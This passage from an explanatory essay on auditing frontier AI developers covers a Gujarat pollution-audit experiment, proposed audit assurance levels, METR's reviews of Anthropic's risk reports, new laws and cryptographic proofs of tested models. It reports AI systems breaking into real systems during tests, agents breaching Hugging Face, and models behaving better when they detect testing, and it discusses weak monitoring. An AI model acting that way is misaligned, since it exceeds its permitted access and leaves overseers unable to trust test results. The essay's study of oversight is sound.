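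- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Checking only one reading in five can still deter auditors from inventing readings. If the selections are independent, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) that someone will repeat at least one of them.

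Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings sat just below it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from using better auditors.

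About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants under the new system also polluted less. Their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, with the largest reductions among the dirtiest plants. That fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit.

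Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most, although other evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped in its own right. About 30% of plants under the new system filed no audit report in a given year. Auditors also arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly on the day and switch them off afterwards. Even an honest auditor would then report too little pollution, much as an honest tester would report too few harmful answers from a model that detects that it is being tested and behaves better.

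### What carries over to AI

The same auditor may report honestly or dishonestly depending on who pays and whether anyone repeats the work. This is the finding most likely to carry over to AI audits. New York employers that pay for their own bias audits are in much the same position as Gujarat's plants were before the experiment.

Repeat checks would suit some AI figures well. A second team could rerun a harmful-answer test on the same model with fresh questions from the same pool, and a regulator could pay the first team according to how closely the results agreed. This would be much harder for a claim that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer. Competent evaluators might honestly disagree about a model's future behaviour, whereas competent laboratories should roughly agree on how much sulphur dioxide is in a chimney. The regulator could not pay the evaluators for accuracy because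 there is no known right answer to compare their judgements with.

The market for AI evaluators is also much smaller than Gujarat's audit market. The state had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, enough for random assignment to be meaningful. Only a few organisations have the skills to evaluate the most advanced models, and a developer might have good reason to refuse one of them, for example if the evaluator's computer security was too weak to protect the model's weights.

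Finally, the Gujarat regulator punished polluters when it had evidence against them. Between 2008 and 2011 it took 4,269 actions against plants in the sample, from sending warning letters to cutting off their utilities. If the regulator had ignored the audits, more accurate readings would have given the plants no reason to pollute less.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a system of audits for the developers of the most capable models. Auditors would check a company's own safety claims and compare its practices with its stated policies, the law and good practice elsewhere. They would cover the whole company, including models that only its staff use. (Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies and could gain from such a system.)

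An audit can mean anything from reading a company's documents to searching its servers, so the proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify:

| Level | What it means | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Recommended as a starting point for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a fuller view of the organisation | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
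| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out deception serious enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

The chatbot company's missing 30% of conversations shows why the levels matter. An auditor who accepts the company's description of its records could easily miss the gap, while one who can interview engineers and inspect billing data would have a good chance of finding it. Depending on the level, auditors might see the inside of a model, how the company trained it and uses its computing power, and the minutes of its safety decisions. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises.

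The proposal by Brundage and colleagues responds to Goodhart's law mainly by letting auditors, rather than the company, choose the metrics. Auditors could also change the scope when something looks wrong, and they would protect their criteria against gaming. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditing could otherwise turn into a "checkbox exercise". They also want procedures to be transparent, automated and reproducible where possible, but a company can prepare for a procedure that it knows in detail. Keeping the test questions secret would reduce this conflict but not remove it.

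Their findings would come with stated assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer held. An audit of the chatbot in March might expire in April if the company replaced the model or loosened its filters.

Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, requiring waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and using standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that has supervised the auditors of US public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. They say that ways of paying auditors without making them dependent on their clients urgently need exploration, so the reform most like Gujarat's central fund is among the least developed.

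### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has come closest to publicly auditing a leading developer. It has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

In May, METR (2026) published its review of the section of an Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no", which in a survey of 20 people would move the result by about 5 percentage points. METR also thought the survey had too few participants and answer options to provide much evidence about risk. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low, but later evidence, including its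 own tests of the model, led it to agree. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response.

The October review covered the risk that a model might act against its developer's wishes in high-stakes settings. The review was fairly light, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe it in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The three METR staff members worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the company's records or systems. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions.

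Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their conclusion could therefore stop holding as models become more capable, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same.

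Access to the internal version also changed their view of one safeguard, Anthropic's monitoring. The internal version contained examples that made the monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought, and readers of the public version could not have discovered this because those examples were left out.

By then Anthropic had agreed to give METR much more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. The team's six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes'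 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

That power mattered almost at once, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR saw extensive private data for the assessment, but Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had removed material, and describe in general terms what was missing.

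METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The part that Anthropic removed contains much of the evidence that would help readers judge how close the call was.

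### Is an embedded evaluator independent?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away, and social ties to AI companies that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR has disclosed strong ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

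The criticism of METR's authority is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic could end this arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors. But METR has called the company's evidence inadequate and corrected its figures in published reviews, which one would not expect from a captured auditor. The ties give readers a reason to want a second evaluator, but they don't by themselves show that METR was lenient.

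The main argument for embedding evaluators is that testing only finished models, and only briefly, is too late. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that short tests of finished models could not have caught this incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The point about timing is sound, though Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it is taking steps to become an embedded evaluator.

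Outside scrutiny can also improve a company's figures before an auditor reports anything. After searching about 141,000 test transcripts, Anthropic disclosed in July three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material to send to METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The original count was probably honest, but Anthropic might not have discovered the error if nobody outside had asked for the records.

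### Publish the evidence or verify the claim?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the current enthusiasm for auditing is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) addresses the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Cotra argues that companies' claims about this risk are too vague to prove or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring it. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but if those tests measure the wrong thing, passing the audit makes a bad method look credible.

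Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy what works, which is difficult now because they have social and legal reasons not to share details privately. Scientists outside the industry, who don't profit from faster development, could help write safety standards. Readers could also judge whether an evaluator investigated carefully or went easy on the company, which is hard to tell when only the verdict is published.

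One argument for auditing is that companies can't reasonably publish everything. A detailed account of how a monitor works would help people evade it, and training methods have great commercial value. Companies also choose which evidence to publish. Publishing more pages might not have corrected the flattering picture of Anthropic's monitoring if the company had still left out the awkward examples. Most customers and insurers also can't interpret hundreds of pages of test results, so they need someone competent to do it for them.

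The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Cotra wants outside investigators to have access to companies, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to publish their reasoning. They differ mainly over how much weight to give a verdict when most of the evidence behind it has to stay secret, as in METR's November assessment. Cotra would presumably give such a verdict little weight in setting standards, while Brundage and colleagues consider it normal, since financial auditors routinely reach conclusions from private records.

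However, AI evaluators have no agreed rules for assessing loss of control that compare to financial auditors' accounting rules. So Cotra seems right about claims such as "the risk is low". The case for auditing is stronger for claims such as "fewer than 0.1% of conversations contained a harmful answer", because an auditor with the records can find the company wrong. When a vague claim rests on secret evidence, a second evaluator could examine the same material without seeing the first one's conclusion, much as Gujarat's engineering colleges rechecked pollution readings. If the two disagreed, readers would at least know that the conclusion depended on the evaluator.

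### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

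The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require an audit, but it protects certain employees who report dangers. This protection may raise the chance of detection more than any inspector could, since staff know which records are missing.

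*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research organisation, supports the law's basic bargain. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the state checks what they say. But the report lists several choices that California still has to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. It also says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. (One of the writers has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.)

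The amount of detail the state requires may matter most. If the law penalizes false statements but doesn't require specific figures, companies have a reason to be vague, because a claim to "take safety seriously" is almost certainly impossible to prove false, unlike a published rate of 0.09%.

New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. In the EU, the AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models and to have independent evaluators test it. They can skip the independent tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose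 models in August 2026. Meta refused to sign the code but must still meet its duties under the Act.

The deterrence formula gives a rough comparison of these penalties. The last column assumes one violation, a 10% chance of detection and no other cost to the company:

| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain it would deter |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $100,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $100,000, then $300,000 |
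| EU AI Act, for a company with revenue of €50 billion | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €1.5 billion | €150 million |

A single $1 million fine would not outweigh a gain of $10 million, even if detection were certain. Repeated violations, bad publicity and lawsuits can raise the cost well above these figures, but the state fines alone are small for companies of this size.

### Telling investors that the AI works

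Companies that lie to investors about AI can face penalties under US securities law, even if no AI law covers them. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a total of $400,000 over false claims about how they used AI. In 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They allege that the founder raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when the automation rate was effectively zero and workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

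Selective reporting is harder to challenge legally. In *Macquarie v. Moab*, also in 2024, the Supreme Court held that the SEC's main anti-fraud rule covers half-truths but not pure silence. The chatbot company has probably not broken that rule if it tells investors nothing about severe answers, but it may have if it tells them that harmful answers have halved and leaves out that severe ones have doubled. The omission must also matter to a reasonable investor, so the law protects users only when harm to them could affect the share price.

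Consumer law has dealt more directly with how companies define their numbers. Pieces Technologies, which sold software for summarising hospital records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate, and Pieces settled in September 2024 while denying wrongdoing. The settlement requires the company either to explain what any such metric means and how it is calculated, or to hire an independent auditor to check the claim. Regulators could reasonably require the same for every figure in a system card.

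### The industry's own standards body

Auditors need standards, and AI companies may be the first to write them. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The companies know more about their models than any government does, and they could probably agree on a denominator for attack success rates faster than a legislature could. But they would be choosing the measures others use to judge them. A standard that all three already meet would require no changes from them and could still reassure the public. The body would be more convincing if outsiders could publish objections to a draft, and if someone other than its members picked and paid the auditors.

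### Proving which model took the test

Cryptography offers a way to check one part of a reported score without trusting the company or seeing its secrets. Suppose the chatbot company wants to prove that its released model refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests:

1. The company publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. Changing even one weight would change the code.
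2. An auditor supplies the 1,000 requests after the company has published the code.
3. The company runs the model and produces a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that these answers came from the weights behind that code. The proof does not reveal the weights.
4. Anyone can check the proof, and the auditor grades the answers.

Tobin South and colleagues demonstrated the idea in 2024 on several kinds of machine-learning model. Producing such a proof takes far more computing power than running the model, which makes it impractical for the largest models. Another method, which needs less computing power, uses secure chips that sign a record of which program they ran on which data, but it requires trusting the chip's maker.

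The proof would stop the company from testing one model and reporting the result as another's. It could also help after release. Suppose the company secretly uses a weaker model for 5% of its answers, and an auditor demands proofs for 60 random answers given to users. The chance that at least one comes from the wrong model is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. A check like this would also expose a company that had tested a special version, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena.

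However, a company could commit to ten models, test them all and reveal only the best result, unless it had to register every test in advance. The proof covers the weights, so it doesn't show which filters or standing instructions the product uses unless the company commits to those too. It also doesn't show whether the requests resemble what real users ask, so a company could attach a valid proof to a refusal rate from 1,000 requests that no real attacker would make. The proof doesn't show whether the grader correctly identifies harmful answers either, or whether the model behaved well because it recognised a test.
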